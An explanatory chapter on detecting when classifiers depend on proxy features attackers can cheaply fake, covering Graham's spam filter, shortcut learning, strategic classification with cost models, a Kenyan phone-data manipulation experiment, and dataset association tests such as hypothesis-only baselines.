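# Detecting when a classifier relies on features that attackers can cheaply fake

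## Proxy features, shortcuts and the attacker's point of view

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "spam" or "legitimate" for an email, or "fraudulent" or "genuine" for a card payment. Developers usually build one by collecting examples, labelling each with its correct category, and running a learning algorithm that adjusts the classifier until its answers match the labels. This is called training. A feature is any property of the input that could bear on the answer, from a single word to the age of the sender's account. Developers don't specify which features ought to matter, so the algorithm uses whatever separates the labelled examples, including some features that have little to do with the classifier's purpose. Attackers can sometimes add such features to an input with little effort to get a wrong answer.

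Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, described a filter simple enough to work through by hand. Graham, a programmer, gathered about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones and counted how often each word occurred in each pile, including words in the headers and the formatting code. From the counts he computed, for each word, a probability that a message containing it is spam, and kept that figure between 0.01 and 0.99. Given a new message, the filter picks the fifteen words whose probabilities lie furthest from a neutral 0.5 and combines them:

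$$P = \frac{p_1 p_2 \cdots p_{15}}{p_1 p_2 \cdots p_{15} + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_{15})}$$

The filter marks a message as spam if the result is above 0.9. On Graham's own mail, it missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and blocked no legitimate messages.

The formula is easier to read as odds. Each word multiplies the odds of spam by $p/(1-p)$, so a word with $p = 0.99$ multiplies them by 99, a word with $p = 0.01$ divides them by 99, and the two cancel. Words typical of legitimate mail therefore affect the score as much as words typical of spam. Graham noticed that "though", "tonight" and "apparently", which spammers seldom wrote, lowered the score as much as "unsubscribe" raised it.

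### Proxies, core features and shortcuts

A core feature is a property that makes the label true. In spam, it is the sales pitch, because a message without one is no longer spam. A proxy feature correlates with the label in the training data but doesn't make the label true. The word "though" is a proxy, since an unwanted advertisement that contains it is still spam.

Some proxies arise by accident from who collected the data. In UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Spambase* (1999), a set of 4,601 emails, the word "george" and the telephone area code 650 indicate legitimate mail because the legitimate messages came from particular people's work and personal files. (One of the dataset's creators is George Forman.) According to the documentation, such words are useful for a personal filter, but anyone building a general one should hide them or collect mail much more widely.

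Steinmann and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, call these accidents sampling-induced and distinguish them from world-induced correlations, which exist in the world itself. Their standard world-induced example is a bird classifier that uses the background, since waterbirds really do spend more time near water. The correlation for "though" is also world-induced, because spammers did write in a narrow vocabulary. Collecting more mail from the same period would remove the correlation for "george" but not the one for "though".

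A shortcut is a decision rule that rests on proxies, works on data like the training data and fails elsewhere. The idea comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which reaches it by narrowing down the set of possible rules. Only some rules fit the training examples, and only some of those also fit new examples from the same source, which is what an ordinary accuracy test checks. Shortcuts and the intended rule both pass that test, and they perform differently only on data that differ systematically from the training set.

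Researchers do not agree on how to define shortcuts and spurious correlations. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, list three criteria in use for a shortcut feature: it fails when the data shift, it does not cause the label, or small adversarial changes break it. They add a relative criterion, under which one feature is a shortcut compared with another if the model's errors show a stronger mistaken dependence on it. This criterion is very broad, because their theorem implies that any model with less than perfect accuracy has some shortcut relative to the core feature. Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Mirage*, define a spurious correlation as one that involves an attribute that does not predict the label and appears in several classes. Steinmann and colleagues, responding to an earlier version of that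 survey, object that a cue can match the label perfectly in the data and still be spurious.

Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, counted the reasons that 287 papers gave for calling a correlation spurious. Failure to generalise came up in 44% of them, irrelevance to the task in 36%, harm in 28% and unlikeness to human judgement in 18%. Only 12 papers, or 4%, used the causal definition that statisticians use. None of the reasons was how easily an attacker could imitate a cue. The robustness criterion in Li and colleagues' list comes closest, since it assumes an adversary.

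### Why training settles on easy cues

Training rewards correct answers on the examples, however the classifier reaches them. When several cues would each give the correct answers, the labels do not determine which one the classifier uses. Geirhos and colleagues name four influences on the choice: the network's architecture, the training data, the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) and the optimisation procedure. Cross-entropy, the most common loss function for classification, encourages a network to stop learning once it has found one simple predictor. The usual optimisation methods also tend to produce simple functions.

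Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, tested how far networks favor a feature that is easy to extract over one that is more accurate. They built artificial data from two hidden quantities, a core feature and a shortcut, and controlled each one's predictivity (how often it gives the right label) and availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input). In one setting the core feature gave the right label 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, but the shortcut appeared in the input at 64 times the scale. They then measured how closely the trained network's decisions followed each feature over a grid of 900 test points, and subtracted the same figure for the statistically optimal classifier. The networks relied on the less predictive but more available shortcut more than the optimal classifier did, and this bias grew with depth. Linear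 models showed very little of it, but a single hidden layer with a nonlinear response was enough to produce it.

Graham's filter adds up evidence word by word, much as a linear model does, so its dependence on "though" comes from the mail he counted and not from a bias towards easy cues. A deep network trained on the same mail would probably be affected by both the mail and this bias.

Li and colleagues tracked how the preference developed during training on images of handwritten digits whose colour correlated with their class. The network learned colour almost immediately and shape only later. Random noise in the images strengthened the dependence on colour, while training on smaller batches weakened it. Predictivity and availability are harder to separate in ordinary data than in Hermann and colleagues' design. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), a cue became easier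 to learn as its correlation with the true label rose.

### Correlation, use and profit

It is easy to confuse whether a feature correlates with the label in the data, whether the trained model uses it, and whether an attacker can exploit it. A feature can correlate with the label without the model using it, and the model can use a feature that an attacker can't exploit.

A feature can correlate with the label without the classifier using it, as a toy experiment by Geirhos and colleagues shows. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Three cues separated the classes: shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), and location (stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left, moons in the other two corners). When the experimenters moved the objects to other positions, the network fell to random guessing, so it had made no effective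 use of pixel count even though pixel count correlated with the label. An analyst with only the dataset could not have known which of the three cues to worry about.

A classifier can rely on a feature that nobody profits from faking, as in a well-known medical case that Geirhos and colleagues also discuss. A classifier that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token that staff placed in the picture, and combined this with how common pneumonia was at that hospital. It did badly on scans from new hospitals, which is a serious fault in a diagnostic tool, but nobody was placing tokens to get a false diagnosis.

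All three claims hold for the word "though" in a spam filter. The word correlates with legitimate mail, the filter uses it as evidence that a message is legitimate, and a spammer benefits from adding it.

Most of the work on detecting shortcuts deals with the step from correlation to use. Steinmann and colleagues sort the methods into four families:

- **Model utility.** These methods assume that shortcuts are easier to learn than the intended rule. Dagaev and colleagues, for example, train a deliberately small network and treat what it manages to learn as suspect. This yields a suspicion about the larger model and no proof.
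- **Perturbation.** The tester changes the input and watches the output. Sturm's "method of irrelevant transformations" alters music recordings in ways that should make no difference, such as slight equalisation. Somebody has to know which changes are irrelevant.
- **Explanations.** Software marks the parts of an input that mattered to the decision, and a person judges whether they should have. The method fails if the shortcut does not show up in the explanation.
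- **Causal analysis.** The analyst estimates a feature's effect from data in which someone has intervened, or from a diagram of how the data arose. Often neither is available.

Steinmann and colleagues complain that authors rarely state these assumptions, which makes the methods hard to compare. None of the four covers how easily an attacker can fake a cue, which is a further gap for security.

### Spurious and cheap are different properties

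It is tempting to go straight from "spurious" to "easy to fake". The two properties vary independently, and each combination has ordinary examples.

| | Cheap for the attacker | Costly for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| **Proxy feature** | A friendly phrase in an email, which is free to add | The age of an account, which takes months of waiting or the price of an old account |
| **Core feature** | A give-away word in the pitch, which a new spelling hides until the filter retrains | The pitch itself, or the web address the reader has to visit |

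Account age is a proxy, since old accounts can be fraudulent and most new ones are not, but an attacker still has to wait for an account to age. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a bank predicts whether applicants will repay a loan. Income may affect repayment directly, while education may predict repayment only because both reflect social background. In that case education is a spurious feature, but getting a degree just to obtain a loan is still expensive.

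Core features vary just as much in how easily an attacker can change them. A spammer can respell an incriminating word in a second. But Graham points out in *Plan for Spam FAQ* that a spammer who wants readers to visit an address the filters already know will struggle to avoid including it.

*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) models a person with features $x$ who chooses the change $a$ that maximises $f(x+a) - c(a;x)$, the classifier's score minus the cost of the change. The paper calls the response gaming if it changes the prediction but not the true outcome, and improvement if it changes both. Depending on the costs, a classifier that uses only non-causal features can still encourage improvement. In the paper's example, a cause $X$ affects an outcome $Y$, which in turn affects $Z$, and the classifier uses only $Z$. If changing $X$ and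 $Z$ together costs less than changing $Z$ alone, people change both, and the outcome improves. For example, a hiring score based on open-source contributions encourages applicants to become better programmers if that is the easiest way to contribute more.

Borrowers and job applicants can respond to a classifier by actually improving. Góis and colleagues prove that a classifier restricted to causal features can reach zero error after people adapt, provided that everyone whose outcome is uncertain can actually improve enough to make it certain. A spammer doesn't have this option, because changing the core feature means giving up the sale. Core features are therefore useful against spam only to the extent that they are hard to disguise.

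### Accidents and adversaries

A shortcut can fail without an attacker, for example when a photo shows a cow on a beach or a hospital buys a new scanner. The damage then depends on how often unusual inputs occur, and a developer can estimate the damage by collecting such inputs.

Graham's appendix describes a spam that got past his filter by a rare accident, without the sender knowing why. It contained "perl", "python", "tcl", "scripting" and "morris", words from Graham's own correspondence that each had a spam probability of 0.01. It also contained "guarantee" and "prices", each above 0.93. Based on the fifteen words the filter used, his formula gave the message a less than one in a trillion chance of being spam.

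A sender who did know could put those words into every message. This is called evasion: changing an input at the time of use so that a trained classifier misjudges it. Evasion needs no access to the training data. (An attacker who has that access can plant a false correlation there, which is a separate threat.) Good word attacks do deliberately what happened by accident in Graham's appendix. A miss rate of 5 in 1,000, measured on mail from senders who were not responding to the filter, does not predict the miss rate once senders choose their words in response to it.

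The correlation also weakens over time. In the model of Góis and colleagues, the link between a causal feature and the outcome stays fixed as people adapt, while the link between a spurious feature and the outcome changes. Defenders also adapt, so an attacker's gain from manipulating a cue lasts only until the next retraining, and sometimes reverses. Graham observed that when spammers respelled an obscene word to evade simpler filters, his own filter soon treated the new spelling as stronger evidence of spam than the original.

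### What makes a feature exploitable

Exploitability is how easily an attacker can get the wrong decision they want from a classifier. It depends on three things. Reliance is how much the classifier's output changes when a feature changes and the rest of the input stays fixed. Faking difficulty is how hard it is for the attacker to give an input that feature, including how much doing so undermines the attacker's own purpose. Search difficulty is how hard it is for the attacker to find out which features affect the classifier's output.

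An attack can fail because the classifier ignores the faked feature or because the feature is hard to fake. Spammers can easily think of neutral words and add them, but Graham's filter ignores these because it uses only the fifteen words with the most extreme spam probabilities. Measuring reliance on one word at a time can understate the risk, because the effects of words combine. Two words with spam probabilities of 0.1 divide the odds of spam by 81, which nearly cancels one word at 0.99. The filter also relies heavily on a message's technical headers, which record the servers it passed through. These are not secret, but Graham guessed that making them look innocent would be harder than rewriting the text.

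The cost of faking a feature matters relative to what the attacker stands to gain. In Góis and colleagues' model, a person acts only if the cheapest change that would secure a favourable decision costs no more than that decision is worth. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) assigns a cost to each unit of change in each feature. For a spammer, much of the cost is lost sales. Graham put the response rate to spam at 15 per million at best, against 3,000 per million for a mailed catalogue, so a pitch toned down to pass the filter may draw too few responses to be worth sending.

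Any analysis that assumes the attacker knows the classifier perfectly leaves out the effort of finding out which features to fake. Lowd and Meek criticised this assumption in earlier work. Graham's spam filter shows how much that effort can matter. The word "Lisp", the name of a programming language, appeared in much of his legitimate mail and in none of the spam he had collected, so the filter gave it great weight and it worked as a kind of password to his inbox. The word is easy to type, but he was protected because spammers did not know it. He wanted every user to have a filter trained on their own mail, partly because a spammer who discovers one person's password learns very little about the next person's.

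## What it costs to fake a feature

The cost of faking a feature has two parts: the direct expense of changing it, and the harm the change does to the purpose of distributing the content. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) makes this distinction for spam filters and search engines. How this cost combines with the classifier's reliance on the feature depends on what the attacker wants. A borrower whose loan grows with a credit score gains from every extra point, whereas a spammer gains only when the message passes the filter, and changing the score further adds nothing.

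### When every extra point pays

Suppose a classifier computes a linear score $b'x = \sum_k b_k x_k$, where $x_k$ is the amount of feature $k$ and $b_k$ is its weight. In a linear model the weight is the reliance, because one more unit of feature $k$, with everything else fixed, raises the score by $b_k$. Let $\bar{x}$ stand for the features a person would show if nobody were scoring them. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, assume that moving from $\bar{x}$ to $x$ costs

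$$\tfrac{1}{2}(x-\bar{x})'C(x-\bar{x})$$

Here $C$ is a matrix of costs with a row and a column for each feature. If faking one feature doesn't affect the cost of faking another, only the diagonal entries $c_k$ are nonzero. Moving feature $k$ by $d$ units then costs $\tfrac{1}{2}c_k d^2$, so each additional unit costs more than the last.

The person wants the highest score after subtracting the cost. They keep faking feature $k$ until one more unit would add as much to the cost as to the score, which happens when $c_k d = b_k$. So they move it by $b_k/c_k$ units. For all the features together, the best response is

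$$x^* = \bar{x} + C^{-1}b$$

Each unit is worth $b_k$ points, so with independent costs the score rises by

$$b'C^{-1}b = \sum_k \frac{b_k^2}{c_k}$$

If two features both have a weight of 1 but their costs are 0.5 and 10, the person moves the first by 2 units and the second by 0.1. The first change adds 2 points to the score and the second adds 0.1. A test of reliance alone would rank the features as equal, even though faking the first adds twenty times as much to the score.

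The weight enters the formula squared because a heavier weight makes each faked unit worth more and also makes more units worth faking. Doubling the weight quadruples the unearned gain, while doubling the cost only halves it. Unlike the weight or the cost alone, the ratio $b_k^2/c_k$ doesn't depend on the feature's unit of measurement. If a developer records call length in minutes instead of seconds, the weight per unit rises 60-fold and the cost figure rises 3,600-fold, but the ratio stays the same. Comparing only weights or only costs across features in different units can therefore be badly misleading.

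Off-diagonal entries in $C$ matter when faking one feature makes another easier to fake. Suppose two features each have a weight of 1 and a cost of 2. If the costs are independent, the score rises by 1 point in total. If the off-diagonal entry is −1, so that work on one feature lowers the cost of faking the other, the score rises by 2 points. An analyst who treated the costs as independent would underestimate the rise by half.

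### When passing a threshold is enough

Many classifiers compare the score with a fixed threshold, so the attacker only needs to close the gap $g$ between the input's natural score and that threshold. Assume for now that each unit of feature $k$ has a constant price $p_k$. Closing the gap with that feature alone takes $g/b_k$ units, where $b_k$ is the feature's weight, and costs $g\,p_k/b_k$. The cheapest feature to use is therefore the one with the lowest $p_k/b_k$. Mixing in other features doesn't help, because each point they add to the score costs more.

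To close a gap of 1, an attacker needs 5 units of a feature with a weight of 0.2 and a price of 0.01 per unit, which cost 0.05. With a weight of 0.8 and a price of 2, the attacker needs 1.25 units, which cost 2.50. An analyst who ranked features by weight would guard the second feature, even though using it to close the gap costs fifty times as much. Some features have a limit, such as a profile field that an account holder can fill in only once. If the cheapest feature reaches its limit before the gap closes, the attacker has to use the next cheapest.

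With rising costs instead of constant prices, the attacker spreads the change over several features. The cheapest way across the gap then costs

$$\frac{g^2}{2\sum_k b_k^2/c_k}$$

The sum in the denominator is the same one as before, so it measures exposure to both kinds of attacker. In the earlier example, with weights of 1 and costs of 0.5 and 10, crossing a gap of 1 costs about 0.24. Removing the feature with cost 10 raises this only to 0.25, while removing the feature with cost 0.5 raises it to 5.

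These formulas hold for linear scores. In a nonlinear classifier, the effect of changing a feature depends on the rest of the input, so an analyst has to measure reliance on actual inputs instead of reading it from a single weight.

### Rules that anticipate faking

A developer who knows the costs can take them into account when choosing the weights. Researchers call this strategic classification. The developer commits to a rule, people adapt to it, and the developer looks for the rule that will work best after they have adapted. In *Strategic Classification* (2016), Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues showed that finding a nearly optimal classifier of this kind is computationally intractable in general, but that an efficient method exists for certain cost functions. Björkegren and colleagues work within that easier class. Their rule minimises

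$$E\left[\left(y_i - \alpha - b'(\bar{x}_i + C_i^{-1}b)\right)^2\right]$$

where $y_i$ is the decision the developer would ideally give person $i$, $\alpha$ is a constant, and $C_i$ holds that person's own costs. Ordinary regression minimises the same expression without the term $C_i^{-1}b$, as if nobody would react.

The subscript on $C_i$ matters because prediction gets worse when some people can fake more than others. A high score may then reflect either the right characteristics or skill at faking. Spam is an extreme case, since spammers have a reason to add innocent words and ordinary correspondents don't. If everyone could fake equally well, every score would rise by the same amount, and the developer could restore all the decisions by lowering $\alpha$. Faking would waste effort without making prediction worse. Differences between people can also help the developer. If the people the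 developer wants to select find a behaviour easier to change, then changing it is informative, and the best rule puts more weight on it.

A simulation by Björkegren and colleagues shows how large the damage can be. Of its three features, the first is both the most predictive and the cheapest to fake, and half the people can fake ten times as cheaply as the other half. Ordinary regression gives the first feature a weight of about 3. By the formula above, faking should raise the score by about 90 points for the people who can fake more cheaply and 9 for the rest. The squared error rose from 0.25 on the training data to 4,198 once people responded. Retraining on the manipulated data didn't fix this. The retrained rule put almost no weight on the first feature and too much on the others, people shifted to faking those, and the next round of training restored the original weights. After a thousand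 rounds, the rule was still switching between bad versions. The cost-aware rule had an error of 7.27 on unmanipulated data and 6.86 in use. The researchers chose these numbers to make manipulation matter a great deal, so the simulation doesn't predict how large the gap would be in real systems.

Common ways of simplifying a model don't protect it either. LASSO is a form of linear regression that penalises the total size of the weights and so drops weak features. In another simulation, one feature had a true weight of 1.4 and a faking cost of 4, and the other had a true weight of 1 and a faking cost of 32. As the penalty grew, LASSO dropped the second feature first, because it was less predictive, and kept the one that was easier to fake.

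### Gaming and improvement

So far we have treated every change as fake. Miller and colleagues distinguish gaming, which changes only the prediction, from improvement, which also changes the true outcome. The same formula can cover both. Suppose one more unit of feature $k$ raises the true outcome by $a_k$. The person's response then raises the score by $b'C^{-1}b$ and the outcome by $a'C^{-1}b$, and only the difference is unearned. In the first worked example, the feature that was easier to fake gained 2 points. If each unit of it also improved the outcome by 1, those 2 points would be earned, and the developer would have no reason to reduce its weight. Björkegren and colleagues give the example of an exam that induces students to study and learn.

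A low cost can therefore be good or bad, and the cost alone doesn't show which. The same feature can even allow both responses. If a poverty programme counts televisions, a household could in principle sell its set, but hiding it is easier. Banerjee and colleagues' census study in Indonesia, which the 2020 paper cites, found that adding a question about flat-screen televisions led people to under-report owning one by 16% in a later survey, though their households' wealth had not changed. In a survey of research on machine learning that takes incentives into account, Podimata lists telling gaming from improvement as one of the field's key challenges, along with differences between people.

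The distinction matters less for spam and payment fraud, where attackers only game the classifier. Björkegren and colleagues also set it aside, and their model excludes behaviours that cause the outcome. This is reasonable for their experiment because sending fewer texts does not raise anyone's income.

### Measuring the costs in Kenya

The experiment imitated digital credit, in which a lender's app computes a credit score from data on how applicants use their phones. Björkegren and colleagues cite an estimate that 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding at the time. They also recount a Bloomberg story about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study one lender's approvals for several months, then took $30,000 in a day.

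Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid people according to predictions of other characteristics, such as income and intelligence. With the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, they installed an app called Smart Sensing on the phones of 1,557 adults. The app ran in the background and recorded calls, texts, app use, battery level, wifi connections and location, and the researchers computed more than 1,000 features from these records. Each week the app offered a "challenge" with a cash reward. One Kenyan shilling was worth about one US cent.

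In control weeks the payment didn't depend on behaviour, so the researchers could measure each person's natural level $\bar{x}$. In other weeks the app paid for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings per incoming call, up to 250 shillings. The researchers assigned the behaviour and the rate at random. A few participants faced a deduction instead of a reward.

The best response to a payment of $b_k$ per action is to change the behaviour by $b_k/c_k$, so dividing a random payment by the average change it causes gives the cost, $c_k$. An extra cent per text raised the number of texts sent in a week by about 24.5, and 1 divided by 24.5 is 0.04. The researchers' full model, which also allows for differences between people, gave 0.035. An extra cent raised the number of people called during working hours by about 0.5, so the effect on texts was 49 times as large. The estimate for texts has a large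 standard error (16), so the factor of 49 is very rough.

As most people would guess, texts were cheaper to change than calls, and outgoing calls were cheaper than incoming calls, which require somebody else to act (0.48 versus 1.11 cents per action squared). Simple counts were also cheaper to change than complicated statistics, such as how much a person's texting varied from day to day. A feature's predictive power did not indicate how much it cost to change. Average battery level, for example, was among the most predictive features and was easy to manipulate.

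At the other end of the scale, the online appendix to the journal version of *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) puts the cost of one second of average call duration at 3.1 million, and of one percentage point of time spent near the Busara office at 184 billion. These figures are so large partly because of the units. The estimation method also pushes costs towards infinity when the data show little response, so the researchers probably saw no clear reaction to the payments they offered. The figures don't establish that a determined attacker would have to pay that much.

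The experiment also tested the assumptions behind the formula. Behaviour changed roughly in proportion to the payment, as quadratic costs imply, though people seemed to respond less to deductions than to rewards. Paying for one behaviour sometimes changed another. For example, people who were paid for missed incoming calls also sent more texts, perhaps to ask friends to ring. But about 94% of these cross-effects were statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the researchers set them all to zero in the model.

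### Testing the cost-aware rule

In the last stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings if it classified the participant as, for example, a high-income earner. The researchers randomly varied whether the app used LASSO or the cost-aware rule, and whether participants could see the rule. Some saw only the target and the reward. Others also saw the payment for each behaviour and had a calculator for trying out different amounts. Each rule used at most three behaviours, partly to fit on a small phone screen.

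The two income rules illustrate the cost formula. The gains in the table are values of $b_k^2/c_k$ for a person of typical faking ability, calculated from the published weights and costs.

| Behaviour | Cost | LASSO weight (¢) | Gain from faking (¢) | Cost-aware weight (¢) | Gain from faking (¢) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | −0.395 | 4.46 | −0.107 | 0.33 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 0.065 | 0.11 | 0 | 0 |
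| Evening texts | 0.057 | 0 | 0 | −0.121 | 0.26 |
| Calls made | 0.480 | 0.625 | 0.81 | 0.542 | 0.61 |
| **Total** | | | **5.39** | | **1.20** |

Calls have the largest weight in the LASSO rule, but texts account for more than four fifths of the gain from faking. The cost-aware rule keeps most of the weight on calls and cuts the weight on sent texts by nearly three quarters. The gains from faking are tiny compared with average payouts of more than three dollars. Most of the damage the model predicts comes from people who find faking much easier than the typical participant does. The calculation treats the behaviours as independent, although a text sent at eight in the evening counts towards two of them.

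The researchers judged each rule by its root mean squared error: the typical distance, in dollars, between what a participant received and what the rule should have paid given their true characteristic. Björkegren and colleagues report these results over all the characteristics they tested:

| | Rule hidden | Rule disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| LASSO, all participants | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Cost-aware, all participants | $3.71 | $4.13 |
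| LASSO, never paid for these behaviours before | $5.12 | $4.68 |
| Cost-aware, never paid for these behaviours before | $4.41 | $4.11 |

Disclosing the LASSO rule raised its error by 23% from $3.78, its error when hidden. Disclosing the cost-aware rule instead limited the increase to 9.3% over the same baseline. Compared with its own hidden version, the disclosed cost-aware rule performed about 11% worse. When both rules were disclosed, the cost-aware rule's error was 11% smaller than the LASSO rule's ($p = 0.021$), though the difference was not significant for income alone. The cost-aware rule is more robust to manipulation, but it was about 2% worse on unmanipulated data.

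The 23% and 9.3% figures appear in the October 2025 version of Björkegren and colleagues' paper. EconPapers lists the published article in the ninth 2026 issue of the *American Economic Review*, and the errors reported in its online appendix, dated August 2026, give the same percentages. In the 2020 working paper, the figures were 23% and about 8%.

The lower half of the table makes the 23% look less certain. It covers participants whom the app had never paid for any behaviour in the rule they faced, so the researchers had not used their responses to estimate the relevant costs. In this group, disclosure didn't increase the LASSO rule's error. Noise may explain much of this result, since the hidden-rule figure of $5.12 has a standard error of $0.45. The cost-aware rule still has an advantage of about 12% under disclosure.

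The choice of characteristics probably exaggerates the benefit too. After registering their original plan, the researchers added a criterion that the two rules should differ enough to be worth comparing, which they acknowledge tends to select cases that are sensitive to manipulation. The predictions were also weak. In the first week's data, phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income or intelligence, so both rules made large errors before anyone tried to manipulate them.

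The hidden condition gives some evidence about how hard it is to find which changes a classifier rewards. About 75% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the rewarded direction when participants saw the rule, compared with 39% when they saw only the target. People guessing how a high earner uses a phone were therefore wrong more often than right. But they had little opportunity to learn by trial and error, whereas the fraudster in the Bloomberg story had months.

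### How far a cost estimate can be trusted

The cost of faking a feature differs between people. In Kenya, participants who described their technical skills as advanced found faking about 9% easier than the others did. With all causes of variation included, someone at the 90th percentile of faking ability found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th. Costs also varied more from person to person for cheap behaviours than for expensive ones, so the average cost is least informative for the features that are cheapest to fake. When Björkegren and colleagues removed the unexplained differences between people from their model, it predicted how the disclosed rules would perform no better than assuming that nobody would fake at all.

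The average cost of faking a feature may be the wrong figure for security, because a fraud team has to worry about the people with the lowest costs, who are also the most likely to specialise in fraud. The Kenyan participants, by contrast, were ordinary phone users with a few dollars a week at stake.

Few developers have cost estimates, and running a months-long experiment for each classifier isn't realistic. Market prices can serve as estimates for features that people already sell, such as followers and ready-made accounts. Another option is to survey people. The researchers asked 171 respondents, mostly online workers but including 13 experts, to predict how Kenyans would react to the payments. The costs implied by their answers had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured ones. The answers also greatly understated how much costs vary between behaviours. For the seven behaviours in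 the income and intelligence rules, the survey implied costs between 3.8 and 5.9, while the experiment found costs between 0.035 and 3.5.

Even these poor guesses helped in one of two cases. In a simulation with the experimentally measured costs, the disclosed LASSO rule for income had an error of $3.88, compared with $3.64 for a rule built on the survey guesses and $3.59 for one built on the measured costs. The guesses captured about four fifths of the possible improvement. For intelligence they gave none, though even the measured costs helped very little there. The appendix offers a reason why rough figures might be enough. The model predicted an error of $7.78 for the disclosed LASSO rules, far above the actual $4.64, but it still picked better rules. Björkegren and colleagues suggest that the method works by steering away from weights that are prone to manipulation, which doesn't require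 an exact forecast of how much people will fake.

In simulations with the Kenyan data, reducing the weight on an easily faked feature worked better than removing it. In the formula, halving a weight already removes three quarters of the gain from faking. A developer with only a rough idea of the costs might still prefer to delete every feature that looks easy to fake. In the simulations, this made the rules harder to manipulate, but it also removed useful information, and in extreme cases it left LASSO with no feature predictive enough to keep.

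Costs also change over time. Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh (2026) criticise earlier work on strategic classification for treating them as fixed, when a classifier's current decisions can affect later manipulation costs. For example, an account that passes a fraud check then builds a history that makes the next check easier to pass. The paper's proposed method chooses a classification rule while allowing for uncertainty about future costs, and that uncertainty depends on the rule chosen.

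Automation will probably lower some costs much more than others. The Kenyan figures describe people pressing buttons on their own phones. A program that sends the texts would remove most of the effort but not the price of the message, and the cost per text would stop rising with the number sent because nobody would tire of sending them. In the threshold example, the feature with a weight of 0.8 was safe because each unit cost 2. If automation cut that to 0.02, closing the gap through that feature would cost 0.025, half as much as through the feature that used to be cheapest. A ranking of features by faking cost can therefore go out of date even if the classifier stays the same. Features that need a second person's cooperation, such as incoming calls, should take longer to automate, but someone with 30 SIM cards can both place and receive the calls.

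## Statistical tests on datasets and spurious-correlation benchmarks

A feature that is easy to fake helps an attacker only if the classifier uses it. The simplest place to start looking for such features is the labelled data, where an analyst can count how often features and labels occur together without running the classifier.

### Measuring association

Suppose a word appears in 400 of 1,000 legitimate messages and in 40 of 1,000 spam messages.

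| | Contains the word | Does not contain it |
|---|---|---|
| **Legitimate** | 400 | 600 |
| **Spam** | 40 | 960 |

Among messages with the word, legitimate ones outnumber spam by 10 to 1. Among messages without it, the odds are 0.625 to 1. Dividing one by the other gives the odds ratio:

$$\frac{400/40}{600/960} = \frac{400 \times 960}{600 \times 40} = 16$$

A ratio of 1 would mean no association. The odds ratio has the advantage of not depending on how much spam the developer collected. With only 100 spam messages, 4 of them containing the word, it would still be 16, but the share of messages containing the word that are legitimate would rise from 91% to 99%.

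Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is a related statistic. It divides how often a word and a label occur together by how often they would if unrelated, then takes the logarithm. In the table, the quotient is 0.2 / (0.22 × 0.5), or about 1.8.

Neither statistic allows for chance. A word that appears in one legitimate message and no spam has an infinite odds ratio. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, use a test that takes the word's frequency into account:

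$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of times the word occurs, $\hat p$ is the share of those occurrences with a given label, and $p_0$ is the share expected if the word carried no information about the label. The word in the table has a $z$ of about 17. A word found in 10 legitimate messages and 1 spam has the same $\hat p$, but its $z$ is only 2.7. An analyst testing 28,000 words at once, as Gardner and colleagues did, needs a $z$ of about 5 to rule out chance results.

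However, $z$ measures the strength of the evidence for an association, not the size of the association. A common word that occurs in 10,000 messages, 53% of them legitimate, has a $z$ of 6 and fails the test, though it hardly distinguishes the classes. In a large enough dataset, almost every common word will fail. An analyst should therefore use $z$ to discard flukes and the odds ratio to rank the remaining words.

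### Withholding part of the input

Counting single words misses cues spread over many words. A partial-input baseline catches more of these cues. The analyst trains a classifier on a part of the input that shouldn't be enough to determine the label, and tests how well it predicts the label.

The best-known case comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. For the SNLI dataset, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis of each kind. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. The correct label depends on both sentences, so the classifier should have done no better than always guessing the most common label, which is right 34% of the time. It was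 right 67% of the time on SNLI and about 53% on MultiNLI, a later dataset covering more genres, where the baseline was 35%.

The workers took predictable shortcuts. They often contradicted a premise by adding "nobody" or "no", or by writing that somebody was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. They wrote entailed sentences by replacing specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". Neutral sentences tended to be longer because workers added a purpose or a cause. Gururangan and colleagues traced some of these habits to the single example in the instructions, whose entailed sentence used "animals" and "outdoors".

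A high partial-input score shows that part of the input predicts the label, but not that a model given the whole input relies on that part. To test for reliance more directly, Gururangan and colleagues split the test set into examples the hypothesis-only classifier got right ("easy") and wrong ("hard"), then tested three of the strongest models of the time. The best model scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. The gap suggests that the model relied on the hypothesis, though the hard examples may be harder for other reasons.

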